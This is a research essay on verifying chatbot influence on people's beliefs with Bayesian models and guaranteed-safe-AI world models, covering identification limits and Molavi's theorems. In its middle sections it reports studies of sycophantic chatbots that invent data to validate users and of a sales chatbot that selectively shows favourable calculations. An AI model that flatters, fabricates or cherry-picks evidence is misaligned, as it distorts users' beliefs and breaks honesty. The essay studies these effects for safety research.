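# Verifying AI influence with Bayesian models of people when their priors and likelihoods cannot be observed

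## What would a Bayesian guarantee about an AI's influence claim?

Bayesian models of belief treat a person's opinions as probabilities and learning as a rule for revising those probabilities when evidence arrives. Economists and psychologists use the models to describe how people learn and to judge how well they do it. The models might also be useful in AI safety, because chatbots change what people believe, and a developer or regulator might want assurance that a system changes people's beliefs only as far as its evidence warrants. A Bayesian guarantee would state that assurance mathematically and back it with a proof, or at least with an upper bound on how often the system fails.

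Researchers today mostly measure how far beliefs move, by asking people to rate a belief before and after a conversation and taking the difference. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked with a manipulative chatbot shifted by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief it was pushing, while people who also saw disclosures of the manipulation during the chat shifted by 3.3. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which draws on 1,035 conversations, reports that existing frameworks can detect manipulative tactics but that their verdicts do not track the size of the belief shift, and it calls for auditing "belief impact" instead. Belief impact alone is not enough, because a shift of 15 points can be too big, too small or about right, depending on what evidence the person received during the conversation.

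### Bayes' rule and the home battery

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a home battery and believes there is a 30% chance it will pay for itself within ten years. A sales chatbot then sends her a message estimating that a battery would pay for itself in eight years in a house like hers, and her belief rises to 75%. The 30% is her prior, the probability she gave the claim before the message, and the 75% is her posterior, the probability she gave it afterward.

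How far should that calculation move her? It depends on how probable the message would be if the battery really does pay off in time, and how probable it would be if it does not. These two probabilities are the message's likelihoods, and a person's likelihoods together make up her model of the evidence. Dividing the probability of the message if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes a short form, in which odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

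posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and her posterior odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the likelihood ratio is 7. Her change of mind follows Bayes' rule if she considers the message seven times as probable when the battery pays off as when it doesn't, for instance 70% against 10%. If the ratio were 1, the message would carry no information and she should stay at 30%.

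Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Her log odds rise from −0.85 to 1.10, an increase of 1.95, which is the natural logarithm of 7. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), a work of economic theory, defines updating as Bayesian when the change in log odds has the same distribution as the log likelihood ratio. The log scale also corrects a distortion in the before-and-after studies, where the same influence can look larger or smaller in percentage points depending on where a person starts. The evidence that takes this customer up 45 points, from 30% to 75%, would take someone who started at 90% up only 8 points, to about 98%, although the two changes are equal in log odds.

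### Why a model of the person has to go inside the world model

The idea of proving claims about an AI system's effects comes from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that work together. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

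Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain phrase. Many of the properties people care about concern outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that formalising a rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. A specification about belief is even harder to formalise, because the outcome is inside somebody's head. If the specification limits how far the customer's belief may rise, the world model has to include the customer, what she believed beforehand and how she reads a payback calculation.

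Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will often have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose instead that the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification for every member of the set. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, also argues that world models need to include people, because the unforeseen consequences of AI affect the human social world as much as the physical one, and a model that predicts them has to represent both.

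Any guarantee of this kind holds only relative to the world model. If the model of the customer is wrong, even a flawless proof may give us no reliable information about her.

### A candidate guarantee

Put Bayes' rule into the specification, and a natural candidate is this:

| log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) − log(likelihood ratio) | ≤ ε

Under this inequality, the change in a person's log odds differs from the message's log likelihood ratio by at most a tolerance, ε. If ε is 0.2, a customer who starts at 30% and receives a message with a likelihood ratio of 7 may end anywhere between about 71% and 79%. Because the inequality limits the absolute difference, it rules out under-reaction as well as over-reaction, so a chatbot that leads people to ignore good evidence would also violate it. A fuller version would also cap the share of conversations in which the inequality may fail.

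The verifier, meaning the person or program that does the checking, picks ε and can read the message in the chat log. Those are the easy terms. (Even here there is some choice about whether the "message" is one reply or the whole conversation.)

The verifier can't observe the customer's prior and posterior, and can get reports of them only if somebody asked the customer at the right moments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 after every message from a persuading AI, and they warn that repeated questions can themselves change how people respond. A person who marks 75 on an agreement scale also may not give the claim a probability of 75%. Near 0% or 100%, even small reporting errors cause large errors in log odds. Someone who reports 99%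 when she means 98% overstates her log odds by 0.7, which is more than three times the tolerance above.

The likelihoods are harder to obtain than the priors, since normally nobody has even a report of them. The customer has probably never considered how often a sales chatbot would show an eight-year payback to a household for which the battery is a bad buy. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) notes that researchers typically calibrate people's departures from Bayes' rule in settings where the experimenter has fixed both the prior and the likelihoods. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) could compare people with a Bayesian benchmark because its tasks produced a sequence of successes and failures, for which a standard formula treats the prior as a count of imagined earlier results. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) is closer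 to the sales chat, because its participants received AI recommendations that mattered for their pay without a transparent account of how the information was produced (the data-generating process, or "DGP").

### Her model of the evidence, or the true one

The likelihood ratio in the formula can come from the person's own model of the evidence or from the process that actually produced the messages, and the choice changes what the guarantee protects against. Under the own-model standard, a person passes if she updates by Bayes' rule given her own model, even if that model is wrong. Under the true-model standard, she passes if her final belief matches the one Bayes' rule would give her based on the actual process.

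The battery example can meet the own-model standard and fail the other. Suppose the chatbot has three honest payback calculations, each based on different assumptions about electricity prices. Each comes out favourable with probability 70% if the battery will pay off and 10% if it will not, independently of the others. The customer assumes that the chatbot picked one at random, so she uses a likelihood ratio of 7. Her move to 75% therefore meets the own-model standard exactly. But the chatbot shows a favourable calculation whenever it has one, without telling her anything false. The chance that it has one is 97% if the battery pays off and 27% if it does not, so the true ratio is about 3.6 and she should have moved only to 61%. On the log scale she is off by 0.67, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.2. If the chatbot had ten such calculations to choose from, the true ratio would drop to about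 1.5 and the warranted belief to 40%.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a wary customer thinks the message is only twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Under her own model, she should move to 46%. If she moves to 75% because she liked the chatbot's tone, and the chatbot did pick at random, she passes under the true model despite failing under her own.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this gap by representing the chatbot's true behaviour separately from the user's mental model of it. The simulated user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no fact and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. Each round, the chatbot sees two pieces of data, each of which points the right way with probability 3/5. With probability π it replies so as to validate the opinion the user just stated, inventing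 data if necessary; otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. A naive user assumes that it always reports at random. She therefore treats each reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and twelve more replies on one side than the other make her 99% sure.

When π was 1, the replies carried no information about the fact, and half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, even though they all followed Bayes' rule without error. Restricting the chatbot to true data lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user did not remove it either. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, a user who knew the chatbot's possible strategy, but not how often the chatbot used it, still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, she could detect the flattery more easily.

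A user can meet the true-model standard and still believe something false, because the standard requires believing what the evidence supports. In the same simulation, when π is 0, the naive user's model is exactly right, but a very small share of users still end up confident in the falsehood because the data happened to favor it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the general mechanism. After n pieces of data a Bayesian's log belief in a hypothesis h is, up to a constant,

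log prior(h) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

This sum comes to favour the hypothesis that best fits the world when the data come from the world, but if an AI generates data to fit the hypothesis a user has just proposed, the sum favours that hypothesis regardless of its merits. Individual users become more certain, but the group learns nothing, because beliefs averaged over all the hypotheses users might propose are the same after an exchange as before it.

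They then ran the experiment with 557 people, who tried to work out a rule governing triples of numbers while an AI supplied examples over three rounds. When the examples were random triples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When an unmodified GPT model chose the examples, 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as with a model explicitly told to be sycophantic. This is good evidence of failure by the true-model standard. It is weaker evidence about the own-model standard, because participants reported their hypotheses and confidence, but not how they thought the AI was choosing its examples.

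Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the AI's reliability directly. People answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an assistant. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a consistently accurate record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a consistently inaccurate record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the inaccurate assistant was, if anything, more persuasive. Anyone who knew the two records would have followed the accurate assistant and distrusted the other. But the people without feedback may not have been irrational. If they assumed that AI assistants are usually right and never learned otherwise, they may have been updating correctly on a mistaken model.

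The own-model standard looks too weak on its own for a guarantee about influence, since a chatbot can repeatedly exploit misplaced trust and still pass. Such a chatbot would fail the true-model standard. That standard also has a practical advantage, because part of the process that produces the messages is a machine that the developer can run many times. The developer would still need to know how often the chatbot would send this message to households for which the battery pays off and to households for which it does not. But the standard also counts all of the customer's own misreadings against the AI, including ones that no honest seller could have prevented.

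### One equation, two unknowns

Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and stated assumptions determine a single value for it, and partially identified when they only narrow it to a set of values. If the verifier learns only that the customer ended at 75%, Bayes' rule gives one equation, 3 = prior odds × likelihood ratio, and every row below satisfies it.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
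|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 75% |
| 30% | 7 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 75% | 1 | 75% |

By the last row the chatbot had no influence whatever, and by the top row it supplied overwhelming evidence.

Asking for her prior picks out the row with 30% only if the verifier already assumes that she follows Bayes' rule, which is what is being tested. Without that assumption, the observed change of 1.95 in her log odds is the sum of two unknowns, her log likelihood ratio and her departure from Bayes' rule. The change is consistent with a likelihood ratio of 7 and no departure, a ratio of 2 and a departure of 1.25, or a ratio of 1 with all 1.95 as unwarranted influence. The candidate guarantee limits the departure, but the data do not determine how large it is. Nearly any change of belief follows from Bayes' rule under some choice of prior and likelihoods.

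Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this problem would not be helped by more data of the same kind. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, uses a model of choices in which the size of the reward and the amount of noise in people's decisions appear only as a ratio, so no number of choices can separate them. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the statistician Philip Dawid's formal definition, under which a parameter is unidentified when the probability of the data does not depend on it once the other parameters are fixed. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related problem in their own scheme, where one might hope to learn a safety specification from human behaviour. They note that most sources of data leave the underlying preferences ambiguous even in the limit of infinite data.

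### Whether anyone has tried

The candidate guarantee is a proposal that combines a standard idea from probability theory with the guaranteed safe AI framework. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to verify an AI system against it or any similar condition on people's beliefs.

The nearest existing work is probably the simulated person that Moore and colleagues built. It has a small network of linked beliefs, with an average of three or four supporting beliefs for each proposition under debate. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate arguments and scores them, and the scores shift the network's probabilities. Another language model rated how human the resulting conversations looked, and gave the simulation 81 out of 100 and real people 80. When the researchers matched simulated people to real ones with similar starting beliefs, the simulation's predictions were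 closer than those of simpler simulators, but by so little that they call the result a pilot signal.

A verifier would need something like this inside the world model. But here a language model scores the strength of each argument, and the score is adjusted for whether the simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. It doesn't come from any real person's likelihoods. This is reasonable for predicting people but awkward for a guarantee, because an emotional appeal is then added to the sum as if it were evidence.

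Researchers in formal verification have also used proofs to study systems that include people, but they have focused on properties other than influence. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) developed a probabilistic logic for belief and trust between humans and robots, and analyzed how hard it is to check automatically. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) found that the human models in use generally lacked support for uncertainty, including uncertainty about what the human believes. *FormIDEAble* (2026) produces strategies with safety guarantees for machines that work alongside people whose social identity is uncertain, but the guarantees cover cooperation on tasks, not changes of belief.

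*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees, part of the guaranteed safe AI programme, as a research direction and calls them "challenging to construct". The British research funder ARIA runs a large project in the area, but it stopped a planned machine-learning strand because it had come to expect many of the capabilities to arrive by default (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the project's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann puts cybersecurity first. He thinks timely international agreement on checking AI outputs through a verified gatekeeper is less likely than before. The thesis's long list of possible applications ranges from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains but does not include persuasion.

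Some people doubt that such a guarantee is possible. Commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, complained that there was no demonstration project. One asked how anybody would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model broad enough to be sure to include whatever real people do.

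## Can any change of belief be explained as Bayesian updating?

For a single message the answer is nearly always yes, and the proof takes a few lines. Take any list of states of the world, any prior that gives every state some probability, and any posterior. In each state, divide the posterior by the prior, and scale the quotients by a constant, k, small enough that none of them exceeds 1. Then use the results as the message's likelihoods:

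P(message | state) = k × posterior(state) / prior(state)

In economics, to rationalize a change of belief is to find a prior and likelihoods under which it follows from Bayes' rule. Such a prior and likelihoods exist for every posterior, sensible or not. The prior can be any that gives each hypothesis a positive probability, and each likelihood is set proportional to the chosen posterior divided by the prior. Bayes' rule then multiplies each likelihood by the prior, so the prior cancels and leaves the chosen posterior.

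The customer in the battery example raised her probability that the battery would pay for itself from 30% to 75%. Her quotients are 0.75/0.30, or 2.5, if it does and 0.25/0.70, or 0.357, if it doesn't. Dividing both by 2.5 gives likelihoods of 1 and 0.143. Her change of belief is therefore a correct Bayesian update if she thought the chatbot was certain to send this message to a household whose battery would pay for itself and had a one-in-seven chance of sending it to any other household.

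The same two likelihoods would justify the move to 75% whatever the message contained, whether it was a payback calculation, a compliment on her kitchen or a warning that batteries are a waste of money. In the case of the warning, they would imply that she expected the chatbot to criticize batteries mainly when they were worth buying. That is an odd belief about a sales chatbot, but it isn't contradictory, and Bayes' rule doesn't restrict which likelihoods a person holds.

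### The one limit that remains

The constant k is the probability she gave beforehand to receiving the message. Averaging the two likelihoods over her prior gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.143 = 0.4, which is the 1/2.5 scaling used above. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, k cannot exceed the smallest ratio of prior to posterior among the states, which here is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. So if she is a Bayesian, she must have thought the message had at most a 40% chance of arriving.

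Her prior must be the average of her beliefs with and without the message, weighted by how likely she thought each case was. If she gave the message probability p, her belief without it would have to be (0.30 − 0.75p)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is above 0.4.

| Probability she gave the message | Likelihood if the battery pays off | Likelihood if it does not | Her belief if the message had not come |
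|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.143 | 0% |
| 28% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.0036 | 29.5% |

All three rows have a likelihood ratio of 7. In the bottom row, she hardly expected the message, and not receiving it would have barely changed her belief.

The larger the change of belief, the less probable the person must have thought the message was before seeing it, if they updated as a Bayesian. Someone who goes from 1% to 99% must have given the message a probability of about 1% or less. This excludes very little in practice if the message is the precise text in the log, because a chatbot's exact wording is always improbable. The limit can rule out Bayesian updating only when the verifier sorts messages into broad kinds, such as favourable and unfavourable calculations, and also knows what the customer expected, which a chat log does not record.

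Asking for her belief more often doesn't change much either. Suppose it went from 30% to 60%, fell to 45% and then rose to 75% over three messages. Each step can be explained as a Bayesian update with its own likelihoods, which may depend on everything earlier in the chat. The highest probabilities she could have given the three messages, each based on the chat so far, are 0.5, 0.73 and 0.6. Multiplying them shows only that she gave this sequence of messages at most a 22% chance.

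### A known set of messages

Watching many customers and learning every message the chatbot sends may still not let a verifier tell whether the customers are updating as Bayesians. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, took up the same question for laboratory experiments. They point out that when experimenters test whether participants update properly, they are also testing the participants' conjectures about how the experiment works. If the experimenters don't restrict those conjectures, they write, "anything goes", and even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or a stubborn reluctance to change beliefs is consistent with standard updating.

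Bayesian updating does restrict how beliefs can change if we assume that a participant considers possible exactly those signals that can occur, even if she is wrong about how often each one occurs. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi 2021) restates the restriction as a condition that the prior lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the posteriors. This means that the prior can be written as a weighted average of the posteriors in which every posterior has a positive weight. The weights are the probabilities that the participant gives to the signals.

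For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the battery will pay for itself, the convex hull is the interval from the lowest posterior to the highest. If the chatbot has three stock replies, they might raise a customer's belief from 30% to 75%, 45% and 35% respectively. No weighted average of 75, 45 and 35 can equal 30, so a verifier could tell, without knowing anything about her likelihoods, that a customer who knows these are the only three replies is not updating by Bayes' rule.

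The condition is easy to satisfy, though. Suppose the chatbot has two replies, one that moves customers to 75% and one that moves them to 29%, and it sends the first to 999 customers in every thousand. The prior of 30% is now inside the interval. To be a Bayesian, a customer must have expected the first reply about 2% of the time, but it comes 99.9% of the time. Her model of the evidence is badly wrong, but the condition requires only that the two replies be the ones she thought possible.

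### The signal that nobody received

Molavi asked what remains if we drop even that assumption. The paper, first circulated as "Tests of Bayesian Rationality", gives the analyst nearly every advantage. A very large group of people share the same prior, receive independent signals and turn them into posteriors in the same way. The analyst sees all their beliefs without error and knows how often each signal really occurs. The only thing the analyst cannot see is how often the people thought each signal would occur.

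Molavi's example has two states, H and L, and everyone starts with a belief of 0.5 in H. After the signals arrive, a quarter of the people believe H with probability 0.8 and the rest are certain of H. Could they all be Bayesians even though nobody has moved toward L?

Bayesian updating could not produce these beliefs if people thought that only these two signals were possible. People who received the stronger signal are certain of H, so Q(L, stronger), the joint probability they assign to L and the stronger signal, must be zero. All of L's prior probability of 0.5 must then go with the weaker signal, so Q(L, weaker) is 0.5. A posterior of 0.8 requires H to be four times as probable as L given the weaker signal, so Q(H, weaker) would have to be 2, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1.

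Molavi rescues them with a third signal, one that they considered possible but that none of them received:

| State | Signal leading to 0.8 | Signal leading to 1.0 | Third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as the prior requires. In the first column, H accounts for 0.25 out of 0.3125, so the first signal leads to a belief in H of 0.8. In the second, H accounts for the whole column, so the belief is 1. The people gave the third signal a probability of about 44%, and it would have made them certain of L. That signal never occurs, but each person saw just one signal and so could not discover the error. Many other solutions exist. Molavi's general proof keeps the two real signals in their true proportion of one to three, which here gives them probabilities of about 13% and 39% and leaves 47% for the third.

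The general theorem covers any number of states. Average the posteriors of the whole group. The observed beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event A,

average posterior(A) ≤ c × prior(A)

Rearranging the inequality makes its meaning clearer. It holds exactly when the prior can be written as a mixture:

prior = (1/c) × average posterior + (1 − 1/c) × some other distribution

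The first part of the mixture is the average posterior, which is the average of people's beliefs after the signals that really occur. The second is what they would have believed after the signal that does not occur. In Molavi's example, the average posterior in H is 0.95 and the smallest possible c is 1.9. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, says such a prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior. In the paper's setting, containing a grain is sufficient for consistency with Bayes' rule, and a variant of the condition, stated in terms of partitions of the states, is both necessary and sufficient.

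The 0.4 limit in the battery example is this theorem applied to a single posterior. Suppose a thousand customers all start at 30% and finish at 75%. The smallest c is 0.75/0.30, or 2.5, so each customer can be a Bayesian who thought there was a 40% chance of a chat like the one she had and a 60% chance of one that would have convinced her the battery was a bad buy. This explanation works even if the chatbot never talks anyone out of a battery, so observing another million customers would not rule it out.

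When there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them some probability, a suitable c always exists. Every distribution of posteriors is then consistent with Bayes' rule. Molavi also proves general versions of two older results, and the comparison makes it clear how much the assumptions about the customer's model contribute:

| Assumption about the customer's model | Condition on the beliefs of customers who start at 30% |
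|---|---|
| She knows how often each message is really sent | The average posterior is 30% (the martingale property) |
| She considers possible only the messages that are really sent | Some posteriors are above 30% and some below, or all equal 30% |
| She gives some probability to every message that is really sent | None |

The assumption in the last row is so weak that a Bayesian can hardly avoid making it, because she must assign some probability to a message before she can update on it.

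The negative result would still hold without the artificial assumptions of identical people and error-free measurements, and the verifier would be worse off. Each assumption limits how the analyst can explain the observed beliefs, so relaxing one can only enlarge the set of beliefs that pass as Bayesian. For example, if customers can differ in their priors or in how they read a message, there are more ways to explain all their beliefs as Bayesian updating.

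Extra information about the customer's model would help. Bohren and Hauser (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, add people's forecasts of their own future beliefs to the data and work out when a mistaken model can explain both the forecasts and the updating. If the customer had forecast an 80% chance of ending with a belief of 75%, a message that never came could not explain her updating, because that explanation allows her to forecast at most a 40% chance.

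### Messages from an unknown process

So far we have treated messages as signals whose words do not matter. But real chatbots make statements about the question itself, such as that there is a 60% to 70% chance the battery will pay for itself. We might expect a Bayesian's response to depend on what such a statement means.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, study statements of this sort when the listener does not know what process produced them. In one of their examples, an AI clinical assistant reports that 80% of similar patients responded to a treatment. A listener could treat the report as one message among many, assign it a likelihood in each state and apply Bayes' rule. They prove that assuming she does this places almost no constraint on how she responds.

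An updating rule lists the posterior that a person would adopt after each statement in a finite collection, which must include every plain assertion that an event is true. A rule is minimally responsive if, on hearing that an event is true, the person lowers the probability of every state in which it is false and does not lower the probability of any state in which it is true. Their proposition is that every minimally responsive rule has a Bayesian representation, meaning that some set of likelihoods makes all of its posteriors correct by Bayes' rule.

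The proof again uses the convex hull. A Bayesian representation exists exactly when the prior is a weighted average of all the posteriors in the rule, with every weight positive. Minimal responsiveness guarantees this by putting posteriors on all sides of the prior. The remaining posteriors can be anywhere, since their weights can be small.

For a customer who starts at 30%, the proposition allows the following responses:

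| Statement | Her posterior | Probability she gave the statement |
|---|---|---|
| "The battery will pay for itself" | 35% | 70% |
| "The battery will not pay for itself" | 25% | 20% |
| "The chance is between 60% and 70%" | 5% | 10% |

The weighted average is 0.7 × 35 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 30, so Bayes' rule is satisfied. She barely reacts to the two plain assertions, but when she hears that the chance is at least 60%, she lowers her estimate to 5%. Bayes' rule allows this as long as she associated the third statement with bad batteries, even though anyone watching would conclude that she had misunderstood it.

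Minimal responsiveness applies only to the plain assertions, and Dominiak and colleagues note that even this condition could be weakened. They conclude that something else has to connect the content of a statement to the response. Their own proposal, inertial updating, uses no likelihoods. The person accepts the statement as true and adopts the belief that agrees with it and is nearest to her current one, by her own measure of distance. If she started at 30%, the third statement would move her to 60%.

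This is much more definite, and it does not require people to have a model of how an opaque algorithm produces its statements, a requirement Dominiak and colleagues think is implausible. It might even be a better description of what people do. Its drawback as a standard for judging influence is that the basic form assumes the listener fully trusts the source, so a sales chatbot could move her belief anywhere by stating a number. Dominiak and colleagues also offer a weighted version for sources that are not fully reliable, in which her belief moves only part of the way, but then somebody has to decide how much trust the chatbot deserves, which is close to having to specify a likelihood again.

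### When only choices are visible

A company usually has a record of which customers bought a battery, but not of their probabilities. A purchase reveals less than the probability itself would, since it implies only that the customer's probability was above the level that made buying worthwhile for her.

Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, consider several people who repeatedly choose between two options. The better option depends on a state that nobody observes, and a researcher sees the choices but not the preferences, the prior or the information. If each person may have private signals, the researcher can rationalize any set of choices, even if he assumes that they all have the same preferences, because he can treat each person separately and give her whatever sequence of beliefs fits her choices. Shmaya and Yariv had found the same for one person who reports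 which state she thinks most likely.

Two decisions from each of two people can be enough to refute a Bayesian model if it assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and learns from the same signals in the same way. In Deb and Renou's example, two employers read the same applications. Employer 1 invites a certain man to interview but not a certain woman, and Employer 2 does the opposite. The model assumes that each employer invites an applicant whenever their shared belief in the applicant's ability is above that employer's own threshold, which is the same for all applicants. Employer 1 would need the lower threshold to explain the man's case and the higher one to explain the woman's, so no shared belief explains all four decisions.

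Conversations with a chatbot are private signals. Each customer has her own chat, often adapted to what she has written, and nobody else reads it. Even if two neighbours received identical messages, the test would apply only if they also shared a prior and read the messages in the same way, and the verifier knows neither their priors nor how they read the messages. Weaker links between people may not be enough for a test. In a more general version, Deb and Renou let signals differ in strength from person to person but require that everyone agree on whether the news is good or bad. In that version, if the state can change over time, as the value of a battery does with the price of electricity, every set of choices is rationalizable again.

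### What Bayes' rule still excludes

Bayes' rule rules out some changes of belief. If a customer gives a claim a probability of exactly zero, no message can raise it to 5%, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Molavi's condition fails here because no constant c is large enough. But it is hard to know that somebody's belief is exactly zero. A person who answers "0%" in a survey may mean 0.4%, and moving from there to 5% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 13.

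The other exclusion concerns quantities with no upper limit. Suppose the customer is asked how many years the battery will take to pay for itself. In her prior, the probability that it takes longer than t years halves with every five years added to t. After the chat she gives very long payback times far more weight, and that probability becomes (10/(10 + t))². Her posterior probability that payback takes longer than 50 years is about 28 times her prior probability. For 100 years it is more than 8,000 times as large, and the ratio keeps growing without limit as t increases, so no c works for all events. In the single-message construction, the first comparison means that her prior probability of receiving the message was at most about 1 in 28, and the second lowers that limit to less than 1 in 8,000. The limit keeps falling toward zero as t increases, so the probability would have to be zero.

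Molavi gives the general result that, on unbounded spaces, Bayes' rule rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. When the space is finite or compact (closed and bounded, such as payback times between 0 and 100 years), the theory imposes "essentially no restrictions" on the posteriors if the prior covers the whole space. A verifier probably can't make much use of the tails, because they consist of events too improbable for people to have considered opinions about, and a survey can cover only a limited range of outcomes.

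### What this does to the own-model standard

A verifier who applies the own-model standard, and has to infer a person's model of the evidence from her beliefs, can pass practically everyone. He can set her log likelihood ratio equal to the observed change in her log odds, which makes the left side of the candidate guarantee zero, so she meets every tolerance, even zero. A chatbot that moved her from 30% to 75% by flattering her for an hour would get the same certificate as one that did so with a careful calculation.

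The certificate would not even be evidence that she had reasoned as a Bayesian. The theorems show only that suitable likelihoods exist, not that they are hers. Molavi writes that "almost any non-Bayesian updating rule" is observationally equivalent to Bayesian updating on a mistaken model of the signals. Someone who notices only the arguments they already agree with might be indistinguishable from someone who updates perfectly but is mistaken about where arguments come from.

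A verifier could rule out implausible likelihoods. Nobody really believes, for example, that a compliment on her kitchen is seven times as probable if the battery is a good buy as if it is not. Molavi does not let the analyst reject likelihoods on these grounds, and follows the statistician Leonard Savage in treating probabilities as purely subjective and judging people on how they update, not on what they believed to begin with. A verifier need not be so strict, but once he rules out some likelihoods, the result of the check depends on which ones, and he needs some reason to think that the rest include the customer's own. Shmaya and Yariv suggest one case in which a restriction is plausible, when the experiment generates the information while the participant is taking part, but a sales chat offers no comparable basis for one.

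*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) draws the same distinction when it considers what people's bets reveal. If people can bet on the signals as well as on the state, an observer can recover their model of the signals from their bets, and being Bayesian means updating according to that subjective model. If they can bet only on the state, the process that generates the signals must be specified objectively, and being Bayesian means updating correctly given that process. The second case corresponds to the true-model standard, under which the verifier cannot choose the likelihoods.

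The true-model standard still lets a verifier choose the prior. When the chatbot chose among three calculations, the true likelihood ratio of about 3.6 was too small to justify the customer's move from 30% to 75%. But if nobody asked for her belief before the chat, a verifier could assume she started at 46%, and she would then pass the true-model standard as well.

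## Has this ambiguity misled research on real people?

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run many experiments in which people seem to interpret evidence in favor of what they already believe or want to be true. Few of these experiments established both the participants' priors and their likelihoods. Critics could therefore show that people following Bayes' rule might have given the same answers, and some well-known demonstrations of bias turned out to be ambiguous.

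### Moving apart on the same evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two fictional studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became less convinced. Each side also rated the study that agreed with it about 2.5 points higher than the other on a 17-point scale. Ross and a colleague later wrote that such polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence.

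Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, came up with several such strategies. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each fact depends on others. If the network contains only a hypothesis and the evidence, the beliefs of two people with the same likelihoods must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

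In one of the networks, that something else is expert opinion. Suppose everyone assumes that when the experts are right about deterrence, 90% of studies reach the right answer, but that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes each study a coin toss. The chance that a first study finds no deterrence and a second study finds it is then as follows:

| | Experts think it deters | Experts think it does not |
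|---|---|---|
| It deters | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| It does not | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

Conflicting studies are therefore a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and thinks there is a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. For her, the probability of the two conflicting results is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so her belief that it deters crime rises from 80% to 88%. Bob has the opposite opinions on both questions, so his ratio is 0.56 and his belief falls from 20% to 12%.

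Alice and Bob agree on every number in the table. An experimenter who asked them only about deterrence would have measured their priors on that question but would not know why their views moved apart. In *Apparent Bias*, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2019) make a similar argument about the polarization experiments. They argue that unbiased groups can polarize when the meaning of the evidence depends on a side issue they disagree about.

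These networks are not especially contrived. When Jern and colleagues filled in networks of this general kind with random probabilities, between 5% and 12% of simulated pairs moved apart in their beliefs. But they claim only that the data can't exclude the possibility that the participants in 1979 reasoned like Alice and Bob. Asking participants what they thought the experts believed would test this directly.

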